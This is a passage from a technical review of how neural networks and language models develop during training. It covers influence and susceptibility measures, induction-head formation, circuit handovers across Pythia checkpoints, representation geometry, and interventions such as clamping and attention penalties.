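where π is the share of the posterior in the new solution, and Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in expected loss between the solutions. If the new solution lowers the loss by 2 nats on one sample and by 1 nat on the other, the term is 0.18 when the new solution holds 10% of the posterior and 0.5 when it holds half. It then shrinks again. If the new solution is better on one sample but worse on the other, the term is negative, so the samples can switch from helping to hurting each other for a while. A peak isn't guaranteed, because the covariance within each solution can change at the same time.

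The first test used a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight items in a hierarchy, which separated plants from animals, mammals from birds, and so on. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog helped it learn the sparrow. Once it started to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made learning the sparrow harder. The network's modes explain this change, because the dog and the sparrow are on the same side of the first distinction but on opposite sides of the second. For the dog and the cat, the change comes later, because they differ only at the finest level of the hierarchy.

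To check this, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog, and the effect on the other items' losses rose, fell and changed sign in similar ways. They had chosen the sampler settings that best matched this experiment, so the agreement is less surprising than it looks, but a direct calculation for the linear network gave the same pattern. They also tried removing the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. This raised the loss on the cat most around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most around epoch 6,000, matching the influence curve.

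The language model tests used Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights and belongs to a public family of models released with their checkpoints. The researchers averaged the influence between predefined classes of tokens, such as word endings, brackets and tokens that repeat an earlier pattern. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon hindered each other. The influence between repeated patterns grew from about step 128 and peaked near step 30,000.

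Although the researchers chose the classes, some of the grouping is present in the influences themselves. They guessed each token's class from the classes of the 30 other tokens that influenced it most, and by the end of training these guesses were more accurate than chance for every class.

The public checkpoints are too far apart to show in detail how the induction circuit forms, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. The influence between repeated parts of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then settled. It hardly changed when one or both parts were unrepeated. The attention scores of the future induction heads started to rise just before the influence did. This transition is about as local in the data as it could be, though the sequences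 were designed so that repetition was the only thing to learn.

The result does not fit the theory exactly. In the theory, the extra term comes from a posterior split between two solutions, but the estimates come from small disturbances around a single checkpoint, with a pull back towards it, so they can reflect the split only if both solutions are close by. The language model experiments also used correlations instead of covariances, which removes the effect of fluctuation size. A sudden rise in correlation is still good evidence that the repeated tokens had started to depend on the same weights.

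Lee and colleagues then used influence to predict when extra training would help. In a model with 3 million weights, they multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four during one 500-step window. Without this change, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Windows that began at step 4,000 or 5,000, when influence between repeated patterns was strengthening quickly, made the heads form sooner, in some cases by step 5,000. Windows in the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly. All the runs shared the same starting weights and order of data, so the timing caused the difference. However, each window was tested in only one run, so the effective times might differ with other seeds.

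### The response of a component to a token

Influence connects tokens with tokens and doesn't show which part of the network connects them. To find that out, one can replace one of the two losses with a quantity that belongs to a component. *Structural Inference* defines the susceptibility of a component C to a token y in a context x as

χ = −Cov(L_C, ℓ_xy − L).

Here L is the average loss, L_C is the rise in L when only the weights of C change, and ℓ_xy is the loss on the token. The formula comes from making the token slightly more common in the data and calculating how the expected value of L_C changes.

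A negative susceptibility means that changes to C that damage the model overall also tend to make this token especially hard to predict. The paper describes this as C "expressing" the token. A positive value means the opposite, which the paper calls "suppression". That term can mislead because the formula compares each token's loss with the average. If changes to a head raise the average loss but don't affect a particular token's loss, the covariance is negative and the susceptibility is positive. Some apparent suppression may therefore only mean that the head helps predict that token less than it helps predict most tokens.

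Calculating χ for many tokens and all the heads gives a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. Principal component analysis then finds the pattern across heads that accounts for the most variation between tokens, then the pattern that accounts for the next most, and so on. Researchers don't have to choose groups of heads or tokens beforehand, although they have used a short list of token types to describe the results.

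In the small language model with stages LM1 to LM5, the first pattern at the end of training was nearly uniform across heads and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. Word endings were at one end of this pattern and word beginnings at the other. The second pattern accounted for less than 2% of the variation in either layer, but in all four training runs it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads, and repeated patterns from word endings. The third pattern had some connection with closing brackets and with heads that earlier tests had linked to them.

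The size of the first pattern might suggest that most of what the network learns is global in weights, but it may partly come from the estimator. *Structural Inference* estimates one part of the covariance by disturbing only the head, and another by disturbing the whole network. Let a be the rise in average loss when only the head is disturbed, and r the amount by which the token's loss rises beyond that. Let R be the corresponding extra rise for the token when everything is disturbed. The estimate then works out as

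χ ≈ mean(a) · mean(R) − mean(a · r).

R is the same for every head. If disturbing the whole network affects a token much more than disturbing one head does, the first term will dominate, and the tokens will be ranked in nearly the same order for every head. Differences between heads are therefore better evidence about where in the network something happens than the pattern they share.

### The same table over training

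Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the table through training. They treated each token's 16 susceptibilities, one per head, as a point in 16 dimensions. They then drew the points in a plane using UMAP, a program designed to keep close neighbours together. Biologists use it similarly to follow the types of cells in an embryo.

| End of stage | Step of the checkpoint | What the picture shows |
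|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | A long, thin shape in which the types of token are mixed |
| LM3 | 9,000 | Types still largely mixed, but some spaces have split off |
| LM4 | 17,500 | A thicker shape, with repeated patterns on one side and word endings on the other |
| LM5 | 49,900 | Bands for most types of token, and a "fin" made of spaces |

The first pattern accounted for 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end, so the heads responded to tokens in increasingly different ways. This fits the mixed hypothesis, in which a change shared by the whole network comes first and more specialised changes follow. However, the exact percentages are hard to interpret because the estimator includes a shared term.

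The induction circuit is responsible for much of the thickening during LM4. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second pattern's share of the variation among repeated tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Average susceptibilities to repeated patterns had already begun to rise slowly at about step 2,000, during LM2, and sped up shortly before step 10,000.

These averages rose in both layers, and heads outside the circuit tended to end up suppressing repeated patterns. This could mean that most of the attention heads are involved in forming the circuit, but a head's susceptibility can also rise when its own weights do not change. Once the model predicts repeated tokens confidently, disturbing the whole network damages those predictions more, which raises R and, with it, every head's estimate. Researchers would have to track the weights separately to tell whether the other heads changed or only the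 role of the circuit did.

Nobody had been looking for the fin when it was discovered. It consists of spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented computer code, and tokens further out along it tend to have longer runs of spaces before them. Wang and colleagues infer that the model learns to distinguish spaces by counting those before them. They found no small group of heads that obviously does this, and suggest that many heads may do the counting together. If so, the fin reflects a change that is local in data but spread across components, which is hard to find by examining one head at a time. They can't yet explain how the counting works, and the fin might be less prominent with a tokenizer that produces fewer separate spaces.

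UMAP can distort distances and densities, so a gap in the plot is weak evidence by itself. But the spaces stayed separate at step 9,000 when the researchers nearly tripled the number of neighbours UMAP uses. Four training runs also produced similar plots, although the heads that performed particular tasks, such as induction, differed between runs. The grouping of the data thus seems more repeatable than the assignment of groups to heads, so a description of a stage as "local in data" may hold across runs even if the heads involved change.

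*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) is a larger analysis that needs fewer labels. It clusters 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M. The clusters cover hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of mathematics and code, and the paper reports that the structure persists across model sizes. Following such clusters through training would show whether they separate one at a time or in groups. But the cost rises with model size. *Structural Inference* reports that measuring every attention head at a single checkpoint cost about $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million weights and about $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

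## What checkpoints of larger models show

Measuring every attention head against every token takes a lot of compute in larger models, so most studies of them track measurements that need less compute across saved checkpoints. Studies that score individual heads on a known behaviour tend to find local changes, while those that reduce the network to one or two numbers tend to find global ones. Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of measurement.

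### Induction heads across model sizes

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. Their six full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion weights, excluding embeddings, and 14 or 15 checkpoints each. The smaller models had one to six layers and 200 checkpoints each.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested each attention head on repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how much of its attention went to the token that induction would predict. In every model with more than one layer, some heads' scores rose abruptly early in training, and in-context learning improved in the same window. Before this window, the loss at the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training.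 The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 1 or 2% of training for the large models.

On a passage from a Harry Potter novel, most of the changes in loss were on repeated tokens. Some predictions got worse, such as "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

The stage therefore looks local in both weights and data, but the score detects only induction and would miss other changes in other heads. For example, Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may be learning at this point to combine heads in different layers, with induction as only one of the results. Larger models have more heads to combine. The stage also causes a visible bump in the average loss, which Olsson and colleagues take as a sign of a widespread change in behaviour.

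Ablation could help settle this, but the paper has no ablations for the full-scale models. In one six-layer model, removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to undoing the whole change. That head developed only in the second half of training.

The checkpoints of the full-scale models are also widely spaced. They come at powers of two, so in most of these models they fall at 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one lies inside the window. Heads that formed a billion tokens apart could therefore seem to have formed at the same time. The small models give better evidence because they have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens. They also changed abruptly, at 1 to 3 billion tokens.

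The stage may be even more local when measured by the number of directions in weight space it involves. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training stays within 19 dimensions of weight space for a modified transformer on a minimal task. In the paper's experiments, only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head.

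### Heads that hand over their work

The attention heads that perform a task can change long after the model has learned it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. For larger models, up to 12 billion weights, it tests only behaviour. Each model has 154 checkpoints.

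To find a circuit, they looked for the smallest set of connections between components that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance on a task when signals from a misleading input replace those on all other connections. One of their four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Induction heads and similar heads detect the repeated name, and other heads use this to steer attention away from that name. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it.

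Each type of head appeared at a similar point in training regardless of model size. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart in this range, so smaller differences in timing between model sizes could go undetected.

Tigges and colleagues then followed individual heads in Pythia-160M. One head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head specialised in continuing series, such as predicting "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable.

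The algorithm for the name task also stayed the same. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the effect at each step passed through the expected types of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They didn't shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

This turnover means that a stage can be local in weights even if the weights involved change later. A few heads may perform the task at any given checkpoint, but they needn't be the heads that performed it when the ability first appeared. A researcher who finds the name-mover heads in a finished model can't assume that they took part in the original stage, so a claim about where an ability is located needs to specify the checkpoint. In Pythia-160M, the task stayed divided into the same steps after different heads began performing them.

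A handover is itself a developmental change. It alters a few heads but barely changes the model's behaviour, so a method that finds stages from the loss would probably miss it.

These findings may not generalise far, because the head-by-head evidence comes from one fairly small model and circuits in larger models were usually more stable. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 components each that share 15 would score 15/25, or 0.6. Some of the turnover in this measure may be noise, since a tiny change in importance can move a component near the cut-off into or out of a circuit. Separate tests of what each head does support the handovers, so they are less likely to be noise.

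The method also can't show that a stage was global in weights, because it searches only for circuits with up to 5% of the model's connections. Finding a small circuit that works is good evidence that few components perform the task, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network's weights stayed the same while the circuit formed.

### Features that last from one checkpoint to the next

Another way to avoid depending on particular heads is to follow features. In this literature, a feature is a direction in a model's internal state that becomes active on a recognisable kind of input, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning to rebuild each internal state from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers who train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint then have to match features across checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that this matching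 is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different seeds contain partly different features.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints. Each feature has a separate vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present. If the lengths at five checkpoints are 0, 0, 0.4, 1 and 1, the feature began to form between the second and third checkpoints.

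With this method, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that most features begin to form around one point in training, while more complex patterns emerge later. In the conference version, they relate this to a two-stage account in which a model first learns statistics and then features. The shared starting point suggests a change that is global in data, since features for many kinds of input start forming together. But complex features form later, which fits the mixed hypothesis better than it fits a single global event.

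Crosscoders provide less information about weights, because any component that contributes to the internal state can change a feature's direction, and the crosscoder doesn't identify which one did. *Learning to Read Out* partly avoids this problem by applying the method to the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final internal state into a score for each possible next token. The features it finds therefore belong to a known component.

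A single date of emergence can also be misleading. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and estimates how each feature's effect is divided among them. For a feature that detects "man", the shares are 52%, 1% and 46%, so it matters at the first and last checkpoints but hardly at all at the middle one. The paper also finds that detectors for particular tokens develop into more abstract ones, even after accuracy has levelled off.

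Crosscoders may miss some changes. When *Crosscoding Through Time* replaces the model's internal states with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss usually rises by less than 0.2 nats. That error is small for many purposes, but it could hide several large improvements that each affect a small share of the tokens, because such an improvement can lower the average loss by much less than 0.2 nats.

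*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) estimates that in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, features emerge, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. By the end of that period, a group of about 50 stable features is already largely fixed. If the figure of 40 compares average rates, the first 1% accounts for 40/(40 + 99), or about 29%, of all the turnover, so most of it comes later.

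### Phases in the shape of the whole representation

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim of global change in large language models. They studied public checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. They ran 15,000 pieces of text through each checkpoint and recorded the final layer's internal state at the last token.

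Their main measure is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions these states make use of. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4. If one has 70% of the variance and the others have 10% each, the value is 2.6.

The effective rank first collapses, then grows two- or threefold, then shrinks again, while the loss falls almost steadily. During the growth, the models' predictions increasingly match short word sequences from the training data. Accuracy on trivia questions improves mostly during the later shrinkage. Li and colleagues saw the same phases in intermediate layers and concluded that the representation undergoes a global transformation. They describe the links between these phases and the models' behaviour as mainly correlational.

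A statistic of the whole network can't show by itself that a change is global. If the internal state has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, its effective rank is 100. Multiplying a single weight in the final normalisation layer by ten makes the variance of one coordinate 100 times as large and lowers the effective rank to about 20. This looks like a collapse of the whole representation, although only one weight has changed.

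Agreement between layers is weaker evidence of a global change than one might expect, because the layers' measurements aren't independent. Every layer adds its output to a shared internal state, so if an early component starts writing a very strong signal into that state, the signal can show up in the measurements at every later layer.

The directions that dominate the effective rank may also matter little for a particular task. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on four-option science questions went from 84% to 85%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 23%, about the same as guessing. Performance on this task seems to depend on many directions, but this is a finding about a trained model, not about where a stage occurred.

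Li and colleagues' toy model suggests how changes local to parts of the data could produce the phases. It is a linear network with fewer internal dimensions than words to predict, and some words are more common than others. The common words separate from one another first. The rare ones separate later and reuse the dominant directions, which lowers the effective rank. The rank doesn't fall if the words are equally common or if there are enough dimensions for all of them. In this model, the phases in effective rank thus come from changes that reach different words at different times, as the mixed hypothesis would predict.

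Some statistics are harder to change with only a few weights. According to Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training*, the distribution of attention weights in Pythia models shifts fairly suddenly from Gaussian to logistic, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. This happened at every model size studied at about step 20,000 of 140,000 (about 42 billion tokens), long after the induction heads had formed.

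The shape of the weight distribution can change without most of the weights changing, though changing a single weight wouldn't be enough. A Gaussian and a logistic distribution with the same mean and variance overlap by about 95%, so changing one weight in twenty could turn one into the other. Those weights might be spread throughout the network or concentrated in a few layers. Measuring the distribution separately in each layer would help show which.

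### Two phases, or several states

Studies of smaller networks, mostly image classifiers, have also described training as a sequence of phases in the whole network. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on the same images in the same order. At some point, they made a change of size 10⁻⁷ to the weights of one network.

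Disturbing training early led the two networks to disagree on many test images. The loss also rose along the straight line between their weights, which suggests that they had settled in different valleys of the loss landscape. The same disturbance had little effect after about iteration 2,500 for VGG-16, and after a point between iterations 100 and 500 for ResNet-20.

The researchers also tracked the neural tangent kernel, a table that shows how a small training step on one image would change the network's output on another. The kernel changed greatly in the early phase. It kept changing later, but only within a narrow range of directions, which they call a cone. These later changes were still useful. When the researchers prevented them by switching to a linear approximation of the network, test accuracy was generally lower the earlier they switched.

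These results show that the course of training becomes more settled, but they don't identify the weights responsible. Two networks can end up in different valleys because units in one layer developed different functions. The kernel could show which layers changed, because each entry is a sum over weights and so splits exactly into contributions from each layer. But Zhou and colleagues compared only whole kernels, so their results don't show whether the early changes involved every layer.

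Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained small networks from 40 random seeds per task and summarised each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights in a layer. They then used a hidden Markov model to assign each checkpoint to one of a few hidden states. The model assumes that each state has its own typical statistics and that the next state depends only on the current one.

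In modular addition, runs with different seeds took different paths, and the slower runs passed through states that the faster ones skipped. Adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches merged the paths into one and made the network learn about 30 times faster. In ResNet18, removing batch normalisation and skip connections had the opposite effect. The states a run visits therefore depend on the architecture and training settings as well as the task.

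The states don't necessarily correspond to developmental stages. With the standard ResNet18, all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order, but learning was smooth. A hidden Markov model has to represent even a steady trend as a series of separate states. A single state can also contain a large change, as happened with the memorisation phase in modular addition.

The states also don't show where the weights changed. If the average size of the weights across ten layers falls by 1, it may have fallen by 1 in every layer, or by 10 in one layer and not at all in the others.

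### Changes that come from the training schedule

Some network-wide changes may come from the learning rate schedule rather than from what the network is learning. Researchers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training (warm-up) and lower it later. In plain gradient descent, doubling the learning rate doubles the size of every weight's next step for the same gradients, so many statistics can change together.

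Lowering the rate can also improve the loss without any new structure. Suppose a weight has settled at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, ½hw², and the gradient contains random noise of variance σ². With a small learning rate η, the noise keeps the weight moving around the minimum and raises the average loss by about

ησ²/4.

The same holds for every such weight, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes about 90% of this excess throughout the network. The loss would then drop suddenly and plateau, much as it does in a developmental stage. The change would be global in weights, and also in data if the noise had affected all predictions.

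Olsson and colleagues saw a mild schedule effect when they reduced weight decay in the small models after about 5 billion tokens, and every loss curve bent slightly at that point. The learning rate is a more serious concern because its warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping with the formation of induction heads at 1 to 3 billion. But warm-up alone can't explain that stage, since one-layer models on the same schedule didn't go through it. In the two largest models, the number of tokens per step also increased at some point after 2.15 billion tokens, possibly while induction heads were forming. The smaller full-scale models went through the same stage without that increase.

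The initial collapse that Li and colleagues found is harder to separate from the learning-rate schedule because it coincides with warm-up. Their toy model goes through a similar sequence of phases when trained by gradient descent on skewed data, which suggests that warm-up doesn't fully explain the collapse. In Zhou and colleagues' work, the first scheduled drop in the learning rate came at epoch 80, after the turning point they found, so the drop can't have caused it.

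The schedule also complicates comparisons between model sizes. Tigges and colleagues note that all the Pythia models share a training setup. They suggest that different sizes learn tasks at similar times because they are trained on the same data, which would fit the quantization model. But the shared schedule could also contribute to this pattern. Other model families with different schedules would provide a better test.

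### The largest model with a located stage

The methods differ in whether they could detect a local change even if one occurred.

| Study | Models and checkpoints | Can it locate a change in the weights? | Can it locate a change in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Full-scale models of 13 million to 13 billion weights, with 14 or 15 checkpoints each | Yes, in heads that perform induction | Yes, from the loss on individual tokens |
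| Tigges and colleagues | Circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints each | It finds the components that perform a task, not all those that changed | Only among four chosen tasks |
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | Pythia and other models, with two or three checkpoints compared at a time | No | Yes, from the inputs that activate a feature |
| Li and colleagues | Models of 160 million to 12 billion weights, at their public checkpoints | Only roughly, by comparing layers | No, though they compare the phases with scores on several tasks |
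| Zhou and colleagues | Two image classifiers, compared at many pairs of moments | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Small networks, with 40 runs per task | No | No |

Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter transformer appears to be the largest model in which researchers have tied a developmental stage to particular components. It has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each, and they identified induction heads among these 1,600. But for this model they had only 14 checkpoints from one training run, and no ablations to confirm what the induction heads contributed to the stage.

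The evidence is more detailed for smaller models. Tigges and colleagues tested the causal role of components in models of up to 2.8 billion weights, though they tested the algorithm in the larger ones at only about a third of the checkpoints. Wang, Yang and colleagues located changes by token instead of by component, in models of up to 6 billion weights. Li and colleagues' 12-billion-weight model is nearly as large as the 13-billion-weight transformer, but their measurements don't show which components or tokens produced its phases.

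## Experiments that intervene on training

Checkpoints can show that an attention head changed during a stage, but not whether the stage depended on that head. The change may have caused the stage's drop in loss, resulted from it, or happened at the same time for an unrelated reason. Researchers can test this by repeating the training with the head switched off, penalised or held at a fixed value, and checking whether the stage still happens.

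A part of the network is sufficient for a stage if the stage still happens when only that part can change. It is necessary if the stage does not happen without it. Ordinary training may also use parts that are neither sufficient nor necessary.

### One head is enough, but training uses several

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers on a task that an induction circuit can solve. Each sequence contains two different handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one of the two characters again. The network has to supply that character's label. Labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the network has to read them from the sequence.

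The loss first settles at ln 2 (about 0.69), when the network has learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but is right only half the time. Then induction heads form, the loss drops suddenly, and accuracy rises to 99.99%.

The network has two layers of eight heads, and all eight heads in the second layer come to behave at least somewhat like induction heads. Accuracy was still about 98% when the researchers switched off every second-layer head except the strongest, and also when they switched off only the strongest. Removing any other single head made almost no difference, so most of these heads would appear to do nothing in the usual ablation test.

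They then retrained the network from the same starting weights once for each of the eight second-layer heads, keeping only that head active in the layer throughout. All eight networks learned the task and went through the sudden drop, though somewhat later than the full network. A single second-layer head is therefore sufficient for the stage, and no particular one is necessary. Ordinary training still uses several, probably because this is faster.

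### Holding parts of the induction circuit fixed

Singh and colleagues also used a method they call clamping. They set some of the network's internal signals to their ideal values from the first step of training and let gradient descent train the rest of the network.

In the earlier example of four numbers whose product should equal 1, the numbers start at 0.1 and together take about 48 units of time to reach 0.5. If three of them are clamped at 1, the remaining one takes only 0.6 units, and the loss falls smoothly from the start. A plateau that disappears under clamping is therefore evidence that several parts depended on one another to make progress.

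Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into three parts: the first layer records previous tokens, the second layer matches the final character against that record, and the second layer copies the right label to the output. The runs in the table used a single second-layer head.

| Held at ideal values | Left to learn | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
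| Where one first-layer head attends | Nearly the whole circuit | Much the same |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline with no plateau |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

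The stage depends on parts in both layers that are useful only together, so the circuit is a better unit of analysis than any single head. Earlier work mostly focused on matching because copying seemed easy. None of the clamps leaves only the first layer to learn, so we can only infer that it would also learn smoothly by itself. Clamping the first layer also makes the task slightly easier than normal, because the second layer receives the previous and current tokens separately instead of mixed together.

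The parts respond to different properties of the data. Increasing the number of characters slowed matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the sudden drop in the full network, so the timing of the drop alone isn't enough to identify which part was responsible for the delay.

Copying improved smoothly when the researchers clamped matching to be perfect throughout training. They also took checkpoints from ordinary training and supplied perfect matching only when measuring the loss at each one, which should show how well the network could copy at that point. This loss still dropped suddenly across checkpoints. In ordinary training, copying gets little useful gradient until matching starts to work, so an abrupt change in one head across checkpoints may come from another head that it depends on.

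Other first-layer heads seem to contribute. Forcing one head to attend to the previous token hardly affected training, but forcing all of them to do so slowed it severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying.

They clamp signals instead of weights because the same computation can take different forms in the weights. In one test, they froze a fully trained first layer and trained a new second layer. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same set of starting weights than when they came from different sets. Different networks apparently store the same information along different directions, and a second layer's starting weights suit some directions better than others. Two runs can therefore go through the same stage in the same layer while changing different directions in weight space.

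In a related experiment, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture of language models so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally never go through the induction stage, now did, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This suggests that on natural text, too, the timing of the stage depends on when a previous-token head forms.

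### Suppressing syntactic attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports an intervention on a larger model, BERT-base, which has about 110 million weights. Some of BERT's attention heads connect grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for instance, one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another with "builds".

In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appears abruptly, at the start of a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, scores jump on a grammar test that checks whether the model prefers sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself". This order suggests that the attention pattern enables the model to learn the grammar, but across 25 published BERT models trained from different seeds, the amount of syntactic attention correlated with neither the loss nor the grammar score.

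To test the connection directly, the researchers added a term to the loss:

L = L_prediction + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight that any head places between the two. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three models with each setting and compared them after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | Grammar test | Average on language understanding tasks |
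|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

When the penalty stayed on throughout training, neither syntactic attention nor grammar scores clearly jumped. This is good evidence that the stage seen in ordinary training depends on syntactic attention, or on something closely related that the penalty also removes.

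But guessing would score 50% on the grammar test, so the penalised models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. Syntactic attention seems necessary for the sudden improvement, but not for most of the grammar that the test measures. Rewarding syntactic attention helped at first, but the final loss was the worst of the four.

Suppression also made a different stage happen earlier. In the penalised models, the loss began to fall faster at about 6,000 steps, as they began to use long contexts better. The paper calls this the alternative strategy and argues that it competes with syntactic attention. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps made syntactic attention jump sooner and reach a higher level, and it also improved the loss, though this advantage faded with longer training. If the penalty continued well past the start of the alternative strategy, the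 jump never happened. Removing the penalty in the middle of the transition to that strategy produced the worst models on every measure.

Here, one stage affected whether and when another happened. If the loss split into separate blocks, as in the simplest case in singular learning theory, suppressing one stage wouldn't affect when the others happened. The two stages may use some of the same weights, or they may improve the same predictions, so whichever comes first leaves less for the other to improve.

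The penalty applies to whichever head attends most strongly to a grammatical neighbour, in any layer. The experiment therefore tests whether the model needs this kind of attention, not whether it needs particular heads, so it doesn't show that the stage is local in weights. The stage seems fairly broad in data. In ordinary training, performance on most of the language understanding tasks improved abruptly when syntactic attention appeared, though the researchers had to fine-tune the model on each task to measure this.

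### Training in a few directions

Instead of holding components fixed, one can restrict training to a few directions in weight space. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* describes an obvious choice, the high-curvature directions, which contain most of the gradient. But the claim that learning happens in those directions was inferred from how much a small step should lower the loss. A small step along the gradient g with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η|g|², so keeping only the part of g within those directions should lower it by nearly as much.

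Song, Ahn and Yun tested the inference in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on images, and a transformer on short texts. Once at least 95% of the gradient's length, on a running average, lay in the high-curvature directions, they kept only the part of each update in those directions. The loss stopped falling and eventually crept up. When they instead removed that part, which was most of each update, training went on as well as before. The networks were still well short of the end of training, as the convolutional network had reached 53% accuracy on its training images and the transformer 69% on its texts.

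In these runs, the gradient lay along the high-curvature directions mainly because of the noise from estimating it on small batches. When Song and colleagues computed the gradient on all the data instead, it left those directions almost immediately, and it returned when they switched back. The two methods nevertheless followed nearly the same path through weight space.

They explain this with a loss that has two weights,

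L = ½(1000x² + y²).

Suppose two training examples have losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and each step uses one of them at random. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient of L is (10, 0.5), so its x component makes up more than 99% of its length.

With a learning rate of 0.0001, the average step in x lowers the loss by 0.0095. But the random choice of example also moves x by 0.005 in either direction, which raises the loss by 0.0125 on average. The steps in x therefore mostly reverse increases in loss caused by earlier noise. Each step in y lowers the loss by only 0.000025, but after 10,000 steps y has fallen to about 0.18, and its contribution to the loss has fallen from 0.125 to 0.017. The noise in x also shrinks, because it is proportional to y. If only x could change, y would stay at 0.5, and neither its contribution to the loss nor the noise in x would shrink.

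With larger learning rates, networks can show the same pattern without noise because the weights overshoot back and forth across the steep directions, as in the earlier example where x jumped between 0.1 and −0.1. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) explains the pattern in terms of step size. In its analysis, when a few directions curve much more steeply than the rest, updates along them can raise the loss while updates along the others lower it, even if most of the gradient lies in the steep directions.

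Other experiments also indicate that the steep part of the update contributes little progress. Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2025), in *DOME*, estimated a similar set of directions from the variation between gradients on different batches, and found that removing them had little effect on training. The steep directions still matter for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* removed them from the updates, starting at the first step. The networks often matched or exceeded their usual accuracy, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early in training.

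This weakens the case that learning happens in a small set of high-curvature directions. It also matters for POLCA, which measures breakthroughs along directions of this kind. It doesn't rule out learning in other small subspaces. In *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2021) took 40 directions from the path the weights followed during training. Training within those 40 worked about as well as training thousands or even millions of weights.

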